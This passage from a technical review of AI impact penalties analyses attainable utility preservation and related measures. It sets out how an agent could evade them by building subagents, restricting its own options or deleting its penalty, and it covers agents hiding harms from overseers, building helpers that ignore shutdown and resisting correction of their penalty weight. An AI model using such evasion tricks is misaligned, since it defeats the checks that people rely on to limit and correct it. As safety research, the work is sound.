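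Krakovna's objections to the formula are largely sound. Turner later judged that penalizing gains in the agent's own attainable utility was worse than penalizing the average gain across many goals, though he still hoped for a better way to express the original idea. His 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact but offers no method that reliably prevents power-seeking.

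### Penalties for harmless gains

The original AUP penalty can also be too strict. Suppose a robot has to tighten a loose handrail, and a colleague offers it a screwdriver that it can't get later. The robot can already achieve five of its ten auxiliary goals, and the screwdriver would let it achieve four more. The scaled penalty for taking it is 4/5 = 0.8. With λ = 1, the robot takes the screwdriver only if fixing the handrail is worth more than 0.8.

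Giving the screwdriver back afterward incurs a second penalty. The robot can now achieve nine goals and would lose four of them, so the penalty is 4/9 ≈ 0.44. Keeping the screwdriver incurs no further penalty. This happens because Turner designed the penalty to prevent offsetting, so no later action can cancel an earlier penalty.

As with the master key, the penalty would almost disappear if the robot could fetch the screwdriver at any time. It depends on how hard the tool is to get, not on whether the robot would misuse it. The same applies to skills. If a robot learns to open stiff doors from a lesson it can attend only once, the penalty counts every room it can now reach, including rooms people are happy for it to enter.

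A decrease-only penalty avoids this problem, but it doesn't penalize acquiring the master key either. AUP can distinguish the screwdriver from the key only if the designer chooses auxiliary goals that separate them, which requires some judgement about which abilities are dangerous.

### Which errors would people notice in time?

People would probably notice an overly strict penalty quickly, because the handrail would stay loose and the owner could ask why. The obvious remedy is to lower λ, the penalty's weight, until the robot accepts a screwdriver, but this is dangerous because it also makes the robot more willing to accept a master key.

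Under an outcome penalty, people can add an unlisted harm to the list once they notice it happening. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates to the objective can, in theory, keep a robot useful even though each version is incomplete. This works best for gradual harms that someone is measuring. The website's designers, for example, might notice community well-being falling early enough to correct the objective. But on the electricity grid, the number of outages falls until the blackout, so someone would have to notice the altered thresholds in the code.

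An agent also leaves evidence when it gains power it hasn't used. The robot's penalty is zero, but the caretaker can see that the key is missing and could check a log to find out who took it.

The auxiliary loophole is harder to notice because the measure meant to detect gains in power stays level. A designer could also track the agent's attainable utility for its own goal and investigate if it rose while attainable utility for the auxiliary goals didn't. But that requires a good estimate of what the agent could achieve, and, as with V*_R, the estimate may already be high before the agent acts.

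AUP can give an agent a reason to hide what it does. If people would shut the agent down for a harmful action, the shutdown would change its attainable utilities and add to the penalty. Turner saw this partly as an advantage, since it discourages actions that people would disapprove of. But Turner also expected that an agent planning a small harm would go ahead only if it was practically sure that nobody would find out.

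## What happens when the agent can change itself or build another agent?

A capability penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so an agent can lower it by ruling out some of its own future actions. The imaginary machine that limited the delivery robot's running time did this for one auxiliary goal. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) develops the idea into a general method. The agent builds a second agent, called a subagent, which does the work while the first agent's measured abilities stay the same. Armstrong worked out the examples by hand on small grids, without training any agents.

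### A helper that goes where the robot can't

In the main example, a robot gets a reward of 1 when any robot first reaches a blue button. The penalty uses one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 when any robot first reaches a red button. The red button stands for some dangerous power the designer wants the robot to avoid.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, λ = 1, the penalty counts only gains, and the robot starts eight moves from the red button. Its attainable utility for the auxiliary goal is then 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. Nothing in this world changes unless the robot acts, so the comparison value under the inaction baseline is always 0.43.

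The direct route to the blue button takes nine moves and passes beside the red one. On the closest square, the robot is one move from the red button and its attainable utility is 0.9, so the penalty there is 0.47. Reaching the blue button is worth only 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, so the direct route isn't worth taking. A winding corridor keeps the robot at least eight moves from the red button but takes 28 moves.

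The robot can also build a helper from parts within reach. Suppose it does so in five moves and the helper walks the direct route. When the helper passes the red button, the robot is still eight moves away, so the robot's attainable utility is still 0.43 and the penalty is 0.

| Plan | Value of reaching the blue button | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes the direct route | 0.39 | 0.47 on the closest square, and more on others |
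| Robot takes the winding corridor | 0.05 | 0 |
| Robot builds a helper | 0.23 | 0 |

The helper is the best plan as long as building it takes fewer than 19 moves.

This works only if the robot gives up control of the helper. If the helper would press the red button on command, the robot could best pursue the auxiliary goal by giving that command, and its attainable utility would rise to 0.9. The helper also must not press the red button on its own. If the helper were heading for the button, the robot could collect the auxiliary reward by waiting, so the robot's attainable utility would climb toward 1.

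The penalty was meant to keep the robot from being able to press the red button quickly. Once there is a helper, it only keeps anyone from actually pressing it. Armstrong describes this as attainable utility preservation turning into "twenty billion questions", which penalizes changes in the world rather than changes in ability.

Even the ban on pressing the button can have gaps. Suppose the auxiliary goal gives its reward only if a robot spends an odd number of moves on the red button. The helper can walk straight over the button, pausing one extra move to make the number even. The first robot couldn't do the same without a penalty, because its attainable utility is calculated as if it would try to collect the auxiliary reward, and so wouldn't make the extra pause.

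Armstrong's *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020) shows how much power a helper might gain. A robot walks down a long corridor lined with special squares, and any robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on. The red button is reachable only by teleporting. With a high enough penalty weight, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest special square. If it can build a helper, the helper steps onto a special square and teleports to the blue button. The robot itself never gets any closer to teleporting, but its helper can now go anywhere. Commenting on this example, Turner called the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power the main open problem in impact measurement.

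The robot doesn't need a helper. If it could stop itself from turning while it walks, it could pass the red button without being able to reach it. A subagent is a particularly flexible way for an agent to restrict what it can do.

### Which penalties survive?

Whether a helper defeats a penalty depends on the baseline and on whether the penalty counts gains or losses.

| What the penalty counts | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
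|---|---|---|
| Gains in the agent's ability | defeated | mostly defeated |
| Losses in the agent's ability | defeated | survives |
| Changes in the world, as in twenty billion questions | defeated | survives |

The stepwise baseline does worst because it compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing. Once the helper is running, the agent can do nothing forever and always match the baseline, so the penalty is zero whatever the helper does. Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020) points out that this defeats every measure that uses the baseline, including twenty billion questions.

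The agent still has to build the helper without incurring a penalty. In Armstrong's example, it assembles the helper without legs, programs it to stand still for its first two turns, and attaches the legs last. At every stage, the agent's best policy for the auxiliary goal is to walk to the red button itself, and the helper's two idle turns give the agent time to set off. The agent's attainable utility is therefore always the same as it would have been after a no-op.

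Krakovna objected that a stepwise baseline without inaction rollouts misses all delayed effects, whether or not there is a subagent. With rollouts, the algorithm predicts what the subagent will do while the agent does nothing. The designer could then choose auxiliary goals that the subagent is bound to achieve. For example, a goal could reward reaching any state other than the one just before the subagent existed. The agent would then receive a penalty for building the subagent.

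Armstrong replied that this penalty also has to be larger than the penalty for other useful plans. Designers have to set λ low enough for the agent to do something, and a capable helper could control its effects on the auxiliary goals very precisely. Building it might therefore incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing the task. Armstrong thought that rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the helper does. Krakovna added that this switch could itself be an incentive for the agent. A stepwise penalty with rollouts can repeatedly penalize an agent for steering a car along a winding road, and the inaction baseline removes those repeated penalties.

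With the inaction baseline, a penalty on losses of attainable utility works much better. In another of Armstrong's examples, the robot starts 15 moves from the red button, so its attainable utility is about 0.21. It has to give its legs to the helper. If the helper is independent, the robot can no longer get the red button pressed and incurs a penalty of 0.21. Sending the helper to press the button doesn't avoid the penalty, because the button gives its reward only once and the attainable utility then drops to 0.

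The robot can avoid this penalty by building a helper that obeys it. The helper walks past the red button without pressing it, and the robot keeps its attainable utility because it could have ordered the helper to press the button. So the agent can gain more power than a penalty on gains would allow, but it can't lose more power than a penalty on losses would allow.

An absolute penalty requires the helper to do both jobs. Suppose the robot starts eight moves from the red button and gives away its legs. The helper must stay close enough to press the button when the robot orders it to, but always take exactly eight moves to do so. Armstrong compares this to someone who wants to keep a fixed amount of cash within reach. They can spend or drop any extra, and carry a bank card in case they have too little.

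This problem affects relative reachability less than AUP because relative reachability normally penalizes only losses, while AUP also penalizes gains. The difference doesn't come from measuring states instead of goals, since a version of AUP that penalized only losses would also hold up, and a penalty on gains in reachability would mostly fail.

But only the agent's own options survive. If a helper takes the only master key and would bring it back only for the robot, the robot has lost no options, but the caretaker is locked out. In Armstrong's most extreme example, an agent sits in a box inside its own subagent. The subagent has promised to obey the agent in circumstances that will never arise, and is otherwise free to gain power.

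Twenty billion questions does not prevent the agent from building a helper, since a helper that stays in its box changes very little. But if the helper later changes any of the listed variables, the penalty is the same as if the agent had changed them. The agent can't alter this measure's original baseline, a world in which the AI was never switched on. An ordinary outcome penalty also covers damage done by a helper if it applies to every broken vase, but not if it applies only to vases the agent breaks itself.

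These examples use one or two auxiliary goals. With a long list, the helper would have to keep many attainable utilities level at once. Armstrong expects a superintelligent agent to manage this, because it would also have far more possible actions and wouldn't need to reduce the penalty to zero. That is plausible, but the examples don't show how hard it would be.

### Can a penalty recognize a helper?

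An obvious fix is to count the helper's abilities as the agent's own. A helper standing beside the red button could step onto the button, so the attainable utility would be 0.9. But the designer then has to define what counts as a helper. Armstrong imagines that the agent rolls a boulder past the button instead. Momentum keeps the boulder on its course, just as a fixed program keeps a helper on its course, so it is hard to say why the penalty should count what the helper could have done but not what the boulder could have done.

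Rules that avoid defining a subagent can also backfire. In an earlier discussion, Armstrong considered requiring that an AI's influence fade if the AI stopped. The AI could meet this requirement by building powerful subagents that undo their work only if someone destroys the AI. Armstrong also considered measuring how much information a helper uses. A robot looking for a paperclip behind one of a hundred doors will succeed 1% of the time if it chooses at random, and every time if it understands an announcement of the right door. Where its success rate falls between those two levels might indicate how much of an agent it is, but Armstrong expected this approach to fail without some further idea.

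Holtman, a researcher who commented on Armstrong's analysis, said the problem arises because AUP doesn't distinguish subagents from people. Suppose the agent could reach the red button in eight moves and builds a helper that will reach it in nine. The agent's best policy for the auxiliary goal is still to go there itself, so its attainable utility stays at 0.43. The agent then does nothing, and the helper presses the button.

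If the designer removed the comparison with doing nothing, the penalty would apply whenever the auxiliary goal was attainable at all, and the agent would have a reason to stop people from becoming good at that goal. Holtman compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase. The answer depends on the son's age and much else, and people settle such questions with a complicated web of rules. Holtman therefore expected a reliable penalty to need specific information about the environment.

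Turner disagreed, calling responsibility a red herring and arguing that simple measures had already worked in complex environments. Turner had also argued in 2018 that AUP would penalize building a powerful successor about as much as becoming one. Armstrong's examples directly contradict that claim, because building a helper that can teleport does not make the robot any more able to achieve the auxiliary goal.

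### Turner's reply and concession

Turner first hoped that the repaired penalty, which uses the agent's own task reward as the auxiliary function, would remove the reason to build such a helper. To keep that penalty at zero, the helper would have to limit the agent's ability to do its own task, and Turner asked why an agent would build a helper that did this.

Armstrong, following an observation by a commenter named Ofer, found an answer. Suppose the agent is one move from finishing a helper that will need five moves to do the task. The agent programs it as follows:

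- If the agent finishes on time, the helper restrains it for one move and then does the task.
- If the agent finishes one move late, the helper starts the task immediately.

The task takes seven moves whether the agent pauses or keeps building, so its prospects are the same and the penalty for building is zero. Once the helper is running, the agent does nothing and so incurs no penalty after that either. The agent loses one move to the delay and gets a helper with no penalty of its own.

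Turner added this argument to the proposal as a remaining problem and largely agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis that AUP fails if an agent can restrict its own future actions at will. Turner still expected a solution, because earlier objections to AUP had turned out to be about design choices that could be changed. But Turner conceded that none of the other repairs had fixed this problem, which was some evidence that it was harder.

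### Paying to limit one's own options

Armstrong also argued that these penalties make an agent *time-inconsistent*, meaning that it would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. People do this when they expect to give in to temptation, for instance by locking away their cigarettes. The agent would do it without any such temptation, giving up reward to block actions it was never going to take.

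Suppose someone offers the robot a device that delays its press of the red button just long enough that pressing it always takes eight moves. The robot has no reason to press the button, so the delay doesn't reduce its reward. With the device, its attainable utility stays at 0.43 even when it walks right beside the button, so it can take the direct route, worth 0.39, instead of the winding corridor, worth 0.05. It would therefore give up as much as 0.34 of reward for the device.

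This applies to all three baselines. With the starting state or inaction baseline, the device keeps the robot's attainable utility equal to the baseline value. With the stepwise baseline, it makes each step toward the button equivalent to standing still. In Armstrong's stepwise example, the robot blocks its southward move for a few turns, which incurs one small penalty, and can then take the direct route without further penalty.

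The problem arises because the penalty uses a maximum over the agent's own policies, and the device changes that maximum. A penalty that depends only on the state of the world and a fixed baseline is an ordinary reward function, so it gives the agent no reason to block its own unused actions. Twenty billion questions uses a penalty of this kind, so it doesn't have this problem.

This seems to conflict with Turner and colleagues' proof that subtracting the AUP penalty also gives an ordinary reward function, but the proof assumes a fixed set of actions. A designer can keep the proof valid by treating "the device is on" as part of the state. The agent is then formally consistent, but its behaviour is the same because it still has a reason to enter the state where the device is on.

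Turner thought that some self-restriction could be good. An agent might accept a narrow ability instead of a general one if it only needs the narrow one for its task, which is what AUP is supposed to encourage. But the penalty does not distinguish this kind of restriction from the waiting device, which lowers the attainable utility for the red button without making the robot's actual plan any safer.

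### Would an agent delete its penalty?

An agent that can rewrite its own program might remove the penalty altogether. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove that this depends on how the agent evaluates its future. In their model, each action affects the world and also selects the policy or the utility function that the agent will use at the next step. They compare three kinds of agent:

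- A **hedonistic** agent judges future events by whatever utility function it will have then.
- An **ignorant** agent uses its current utility function, but doesn't take into account that changing itself will change what it does.
- A **realistic** agent uses its current utility function and predicts how it would behave after the change.

Suppose the delivery robot can go only through the hall or the yard, and the damage penalty is set at λ = 3. If the robot deletes the penalty, it will take the hall and break the vase. The table shows how each kind of agent would value the two choices.

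| Agent | Keep the penalty | Delete the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6.56 | 8.10 |
| Ignorant | 6.56 | 6.56 |
| Realistic | 6.56 | 5.40 |

The hedonistic robot deletes the penalty, and it could do even better by adopting a utility function that always gives the maximum score. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that exploits a bug in its text interface to set its own utility to 1. After that, it has no reason to play good chess, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep its score.

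The ignorant robot expects to take the yard either way, so it has no preference about keeping the penalty and might delete it by accident. The realistic robot keeps the penalty because a broken vase is bad by its current standard, even if its future self wouldn't mind.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition and prove that even if a realistic agent breaks ties arbitrarily, any policy it adopts will still be optimal under its original utility function.

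This is reassuring for outcome penalties but much less for capability penalties. The proof assumes that the utility function depends on what happens in the world, not on the agent's changes to itself. A penalty computed from the agent's available policies breaks this assumption, because the agent can lower the penalty by making some of those policies unavailable. A realistic agent would keep the AUP formula and still install the waiting device, because the device scores well by that formula.

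The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent reaches. Everitt and colleagues note that a modified policy might behave badly in situations that should never arise. This makes no difference to an outcome penalty, but attainable utility depends on what the agent could do in those situations.

Penalizing every self-modification would rule out useful changes, such as switching to a faster program that behaves the same way, and Everitt and colleagues think it is unnecessary for preserving goals. To penalize only evasive changes, a designer would need another list of permitted and forbidden changes.

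A realistic agent also preserves mistakes in its objective. If the designers set λ too low, it will resist their attempts to raise it, because the correction makes things worse by its current standard. It may also modify itself to stop learning if learning would change its goal, or to stop exploring if exploring would reduce its reward. And it may still tamper with its inputs. Under the theorem, the chess program won't rewrite its goal, but the theorem doesn't rule out the program changing the chessboard software so that it reports a win.

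### Successors that people can shut down

If an agent builds helpers, people need to be able to shut those down too. One of Soares and colleagues' requirements for a corrigible agent is that it build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands. Utility indifference fails this requirement because its correction cancels out, in the agent's utility calculation, any harm that a disobedient helper would do after a shutdown command.

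Suppose an agent can build a helper that stops on command or one that doesn't. The second is slightly better for the task because the agent doesn't spend time writing shutdown code. The shutdown utility function, U_S, gives 0 if everything stops and −1,000 if the helper keeps running.

| | Obedient helper | Disobedient helper |
|---|---|---|
| Task utility if nobody presses the button | 10 | 10.01 |
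| Shutdown utility if somebody does | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 10 | 1,010.01 |
| Total if somebody presses the button | 10 | 10.01 |

The correction cancels the loss of 1,000, so the agent builds the disobedient helper to gain 0.01. Soares and colleagues note that the same applies when the agent adds hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own code.

The agent would leave shutdown code out of its helper because adding that code usually takes at least a little work, not because the agent is trying to escape control. If an obedient helper were easier to build, the agent would build that one.

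A designer could put a penalty for disobedient helpers into the task utility, where the correction wouldn't cancel it. That penalty would need a definition of a helper, which has the same problem as Armstrong's boulder. Soares and colleagues also point out that two of their requirements conflict. Until somebody presses the button, an agent can't both act exactly as if it cared only about the task and spend effort on keeping its helpers obedient. They leave open how much effort it should spend. Armstrong's version of utility indifference avoids this failure, but Soares and colleagues write that it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and so take bad gambles.

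Another way to deal with subagents is to measure people's options. Heitzig and Potham's measure of the caretaker's power falls if the robot's model predicts that the caretaker will be locked out of the storeroom, whether by the robot or by a subagent. A subagent that gives way only when the caretaker wants to enter would leave the measure unchanged. This is much less of a loophole than in Armstrong's examples, because the caretaker really can walk in, while the robot in those examples keeps options it will never use.

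### Does self-improvement count?

An agent can also become more capable by getting better at planning. AUP doesn't measure this improvement directly, because it calculates attainable utility as if the agent already planned perfectly. In chess, for example, the value of a position under perfect play stays the same when a beginner becomes a grandmaster.

Suppose the auxiliary goal is to get into a storeroom, with no discounting. The storeroom has a puzzle lock that opens after 20 correct moves. The delivery robot can plan only five moves ahead, so in practice it never gets in. It then installs a better planning program and can solve the puzzle.

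| Measure | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, V* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| What the robot would actually achieve | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A policy that opens the lock existed all along, so V* was already 1 even though the robot couldn't find that policy. If the robot couldn't reach the lock without a longer arm, adding the arm would raise V* because it makes new actions possible. AUP can therefore penalize a new tool or body part while missing an improvement in how the robot uses the tools and body it already has.

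In 2018, Turner conjectured that AUP would heavily penalize general self-improvement because an improved agent is better at achieving almost any goal. This reasoning applies to what the agent would actually achieve, but the proposal's formula assumes the best possible action at every step. Turner listed the lack of a formal treatment of self-improvement as one of the proposal's flaws.

Everitt and colleagues call the second quantity in the table an agent's *performance*, the expected utility of the policy it really runs, including any changes it makes to itself. A designer could build a penalty from performance instead of V*. For each auxiliary goal i, let πᵢ be the policy that the agent's current planner would produce if someone told it to pursue that goal. The agent's skill at goal i is then

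Sᵢ(s) = expected return under goal i when the agent follows πᵢ from state s

The penalty for installing an upgrade would be the average change in Sᵢ across the auxiliary goals, compared with not installing it. For the puzzle lock, that change is 1.

The agent may find it hard to predict this penalty. To know how well a better planner would do, it might have to run that planner, so a designer would need to test the upgrade somewhere safe before the agent could use it. The penalty would also apply to ordinary learning, unless the designer exempted the skills the job requires.

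The agent could still restrict itself by installing a planner that works very well on its own task and deliberately badly on the auxiliary goals. Its measured skill would stay level, as the robot's attainable utility did when it built a helper. The designer could add the agent's own task to the auxiliary goals, but the penalty would then also discourage the agent from getting better at that task.

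## What does each penalty cost to compute, and how is its strength set?

Attainable utility depends on the best policy for each auxiliary goal, and finding good policies is the hard part of reinforcement learning. An outcome penalty avoids most of that work. Designers also have to choose λ, the penalty weight, for either penalty.

### What each measure requires

If the designer has a fixed list of harms, an algorithm can add up the damage from a record of what happened. It needs no model of what else could have happened. Finding the best policy within a damage limit takes more work, but if the designer knows every state and how actions lead from one to another, the problem is a linear program. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The problem is to

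maximize Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d

The numbers must also be consistent, since the agent can act in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. Every expression is a weighted sum, so standard software can solve the problem. For the delivery robot with d = 0.45, the solution is the earlier coin toss, which splits the trips equally between the hall and the yard.

The table shows how the measures compare in a world with 1,000 states and five actions.

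| Measure | What the algorithm works out | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Damage done | The cost of each step, from a record | 1 per step |
| Best policy within a damage limit | How often to take each action in each state | 5,000 |
| AUP with five auxiliary goals | The value of each action in each state, for each goal | 25,000 |
| Relative reachability | How easily each state leads to every other | 1,000,000 |
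| Empowerment over ten steps | Where each sequence of ten actions leads | 9.8 million per starting state |

With ten times as many states, AUP needs ten times as many values and relative reachability needs a hundred times as many. But in a gridworld with only 20 states, AUP with 30 goals needs 3,000 values, while relative reachability needs 400.

Krakovna and colleagues write that exact relative reachability isn't tractable to compute beyond gridworlds. Their agent starts with no state recorded as reachable from any other. After each move, it records that every state that could have led to the move can reach every state that could follow it. This works only in a deterministic environment, and the agent also needs a simulator to compute the baseline. They suggest measuring reachability for a set of representative states instead.

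Another shortcut is to learn which changes are irreversible from the order of events. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and others that does this. In recordings of a building, for example, whole vases come before broken ones, never after. A system could learn this without comparing every pair of states, though it wouldn't learn how many options a broken vase removes.

AUP can learn the values of all its auxiliary goals from the same experience, because the algorithm updates its estimate for every goal after each step. But the agent has to explore enough to learn how well it could achieve these goals, even though it will never pursue them. In the AUP gridworlds, the agent acted at random for the first 4,000 of its 6,000 training episodes.

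A few goals can also be enough, as five were in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues point out that if the ability to achieve one goal were mostly unrelated to the ability to achieve another, a designer would need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to discourage side effects.

### Testing AUP in SafeLife

The gridworlds had at most dozens of states, so they couldn't show whether AUP would work in a larger world. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a harder test and wrote that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds.

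SafeLife has billions of possible states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells. Cells next to the agent neither appear nor die, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking past.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned reward for building grey cells in marked areas in three tasks and for removing red cells in the fourth. The levels also contained green patterns that did not affect the reward. Although AUP is a capability penalty, the researchers judged it with an outcome measure. Their side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with where they would have been without the agent. It is 0 if the agent leaves them alone and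 rises by about 4 for each pattern disturbed.

The AUP agent had only one auxiliary goal, which nobody chose by hand. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learned to estimate how much of this reward the agent could collect. The agent then trained on the task with the AUP penalty for the remaining 3.9 million steps.

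The researchers compared this agent with four others:

- **PPO**, a common learning algorithm, with no penalty. The AUP agent used the same algorithm.
- **DQN**, a different learning algorithm, also with no penalty.
- **A simpler version of AUP**, whose auxiliary goal was a random weighted sum of what the agent saw.
- **A change penalty**, which applied to every cell that differed from the start of the level. This is an outcome penalty with a starting state baseline.

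| Task | AUP's reward, relative to PPO | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | Change penalty, relative to AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build cells | higher | 28% | less reward, similarly few side effects |
| Build cells among more green patterns | lower | 63% | less reward, fewer side effects |
| Build cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% | usually no reward |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% | less reward, fewer side effects |

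When only the agent changed the environment, the change penalty protected the green patterns at least as well as AUP. It failed when yellow cells appeared at random, because it penalized the agent for changes the agent hadn't caused. AUP interfered less with the agent's work. An agent that pushes a crate and can easily push it back loses little attainable utility, but the change penalty applies for as long as the crate is out of place.

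DQN eventually earned more than AUP on the easiest building task but did very badly when cells appeared at random. On that task, the simpler version of AUP matched AUP's reward and cut side effects by 48%, but it reduced them only slightly on the others.

According to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, an AUP training run took 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 for PPO and 16 for DQN. AUP learned in fewer steps than PPO on two of the tasks, which partly made up for the time it spent on the auxiliary goal.

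### Why more goals made the agent worse

The researchers also varied the settings on the easiest building task. The table gives average results for agents trained on eight levels.

| Setting | Reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| One goal, λ = 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| Two goals, λ = 0.1 | 29.6 | 2.42 |
| Four goals, λ = 0.1 | 9.6 | 3.77 |
| Eight goals, λ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.27 |
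| One goal, λ = 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| One goal, λ = 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| One goal, λ = 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

With one goal, the agent kept 98% of the reward and caused about half the side effects, but with eight it did almost nothing. This surprised Turner and colleagues because more goals had helped in the gridworlds. The penalty is an average over the goals, so adding goals doesn't by itself increase it. As the paper describes it, all the goals in this test came from the same single number, so the extra goals apparently added networks to train but no variety. If so, the test is weak evidence about whether a varied set of goals would help.

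The benefit also shrank when the agent trained on more levels. With a new level for every run, the AUP agent could still earn as much reward as PPO, but it cut side effects by only 22%. Even on the same task, the results depended on which levels the computer had generated. AUP's side effects were 28% of PPO's in the main comparison and 52% in this experiment.

### How strong should the penalty be?

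Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty weight λ loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks the task reward might be. The right value also depends on the units of the penalty and the reward. λ was 0.67 in the AUP gridworlds and 0.1 in SafeLife, where the formula didn't rescale the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues searched values from 0.1 to 300.

In the gridworlds, λ has a natural upper limit of 1, because the agent gets 1 − λ for finishing the task and never finishes if λ is higher. A designer could start above that limit and lower λ until the agent does something useful.

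In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (2020), Turner, writing as TurnTrout, works out when this is safe. Suppose a robot has three plans, and its designer has one good measure of impact and one poor one.

| Plan | Task reward | Penalty, good measure | Penalty, poor measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver the parcel | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Take over the building | 1 | 10 | 1.5 |

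With the good measure, the robot starts delivering parcels when λ falls below 0.6. It doesn't take over the building until λ falls below (1 − 0.6)/(10 − 1) ≈ 0.04, so the designer can stop lowering λ well before then. With the poor measure, taking over becomes better than doing nothing at λ ≈ 0.67, while delivering the parcel is still worse than doing nothing, so the robot goes straight from doing nothing to taking over, however slowly the designer lowers λ.

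Turner proves a general version for task rewards between 0 and 1. If every catastrophe has at least 10 times the penalty of any acceptable plan, and the best and worst acceptable plans differ by at least 0.3 in reward, the designer has a margin of 10 × 0.3 = 3. As the designer lowers λ, an acceptable plan will appear by some value, and no catastrophe can appear until λ falls to a third of that value. The designer can do this without knowing every plan, but needs to start with λ high enough. Turner suggests starting at a level that allows about as much impact as making one paperclip.

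One commenter worried that a plan could have an enormous penalty but an even larger reward, and preferred a fixed cap on the penalty. Turner replied that such a plan can't exist if task reward never exceeds 1.

But the proof assumes that catastrophes have much larger penalties, which is the hardest part. If an agent can build Armstrong's helper without a penalty, changing λ has no effect, because λ multiplies a penalty of zero.

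In SafeLife, the researchers raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1 during training, the opposite of what Turner proposed. The agent first learned the task, then learned to do it with fewer side effects. With a high λ from the start, it might have learned to do nothing. Raising λ is reasonable in a simulator, where early mistakes are harmless, but not for an agent that learns in a real building.

A designer can also avoid choosing λ by ranking the task and the side effects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a method by Saisubramanian and others that puts the task first and reduces side effects only within an allowed loss of performance. The delivery robot can take the yard route, worth 6.56, if it may give up 20% of its 8.1, but not if it may give up only 10%. The paper itself puts the constraint on harm first and lets the agent pursue its own objective within that constraint,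 so the robot would take the yard route however long it was.

Developers might not keep λ at a well-chosen value. Turner said on AXRP in 2021 that competition would push companies to allow a little more impact, and expected some to go too far. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Turner also lists the computation the penalty requires, the time needed to implement it, and the extra training time if developers start cautiously. The two extra hours in SafeLife suggest that computing time needn't be the main obstacle, at least for small agents.

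### Can a neutral penalty be both safe and useful?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a good λ exists for a penalty that takes no account of human values. He argued in forum discussions that it is hard for such a penalty to prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful things. It can easily prevent catastrophes if the agent doesn't have to be useful. For example, if the task is worth at most 1, a penalty of 1.01 for doing anything makes the agent do nothing.

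Shah gave designing a robot to care for elderly people as an example of a useful task, and suspected that AUP would either prevent this or allow some other plan that led to catastrophe. Turner replied that people had worked on the problem too little to call it unsolvable, and that AUP already responds to human values when people might shut the agent down for doing something they dislike. Shah thought relying on this would turn AUP into a way of learning values. Shah also said the argument wasn't a proof.

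On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna largely agreed with Shah. The host, Daniel Filan, had asked about an agent that deliberately steers a hurricane into an important city. That should count as a side effect, but it is hard to say how it differs from other changes to the weather, except that people care about it.

The SafeLife results are some evidence against a broad version of Shah's claim, because a penalty based on a goal that nobody chose protected patterns that people wanted to keep. But the penalty reduced side effects by only a quarter to three quarters, so it wouldn't prevent every catastrophe. The researchers also tuned the settings on one of the tasks before testing the others. If designers choose λ by watching which side effects remain, λ reflects their values even if the formula is neutral.

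### Adjusting λ from observed violations

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the designer choose an acceptable rate of violations instead of λ. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, makes two changes to AUP. The first is to replace the value functions with any scores the designer likes. If qᵢ(s, a) is overseer i's score for action a, and a₀ is a safe default action, the penalty is

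Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

An overseer could be a value function, a simple rule or a language model. The agent picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the agent's own estimate of how good the action is.

The second change is to update λ after every step:

new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 if it didn't, α is the target violation rate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a step without one lowers it by 0.01. One violation and nine steps without one leave λ unchanged, which keeps the violation rate near one in ten.

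Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate won't exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the default action is always safe, that the agent learns about violations, and that every other action has some penalty. The rate can still exceed the target early on. If λ starts at 0, η is 0.1, and the agent always chooses the default once λ reaches 1, the proof limits the excess to 11 percentage points after 100 steps and about 1 point after 1,000.

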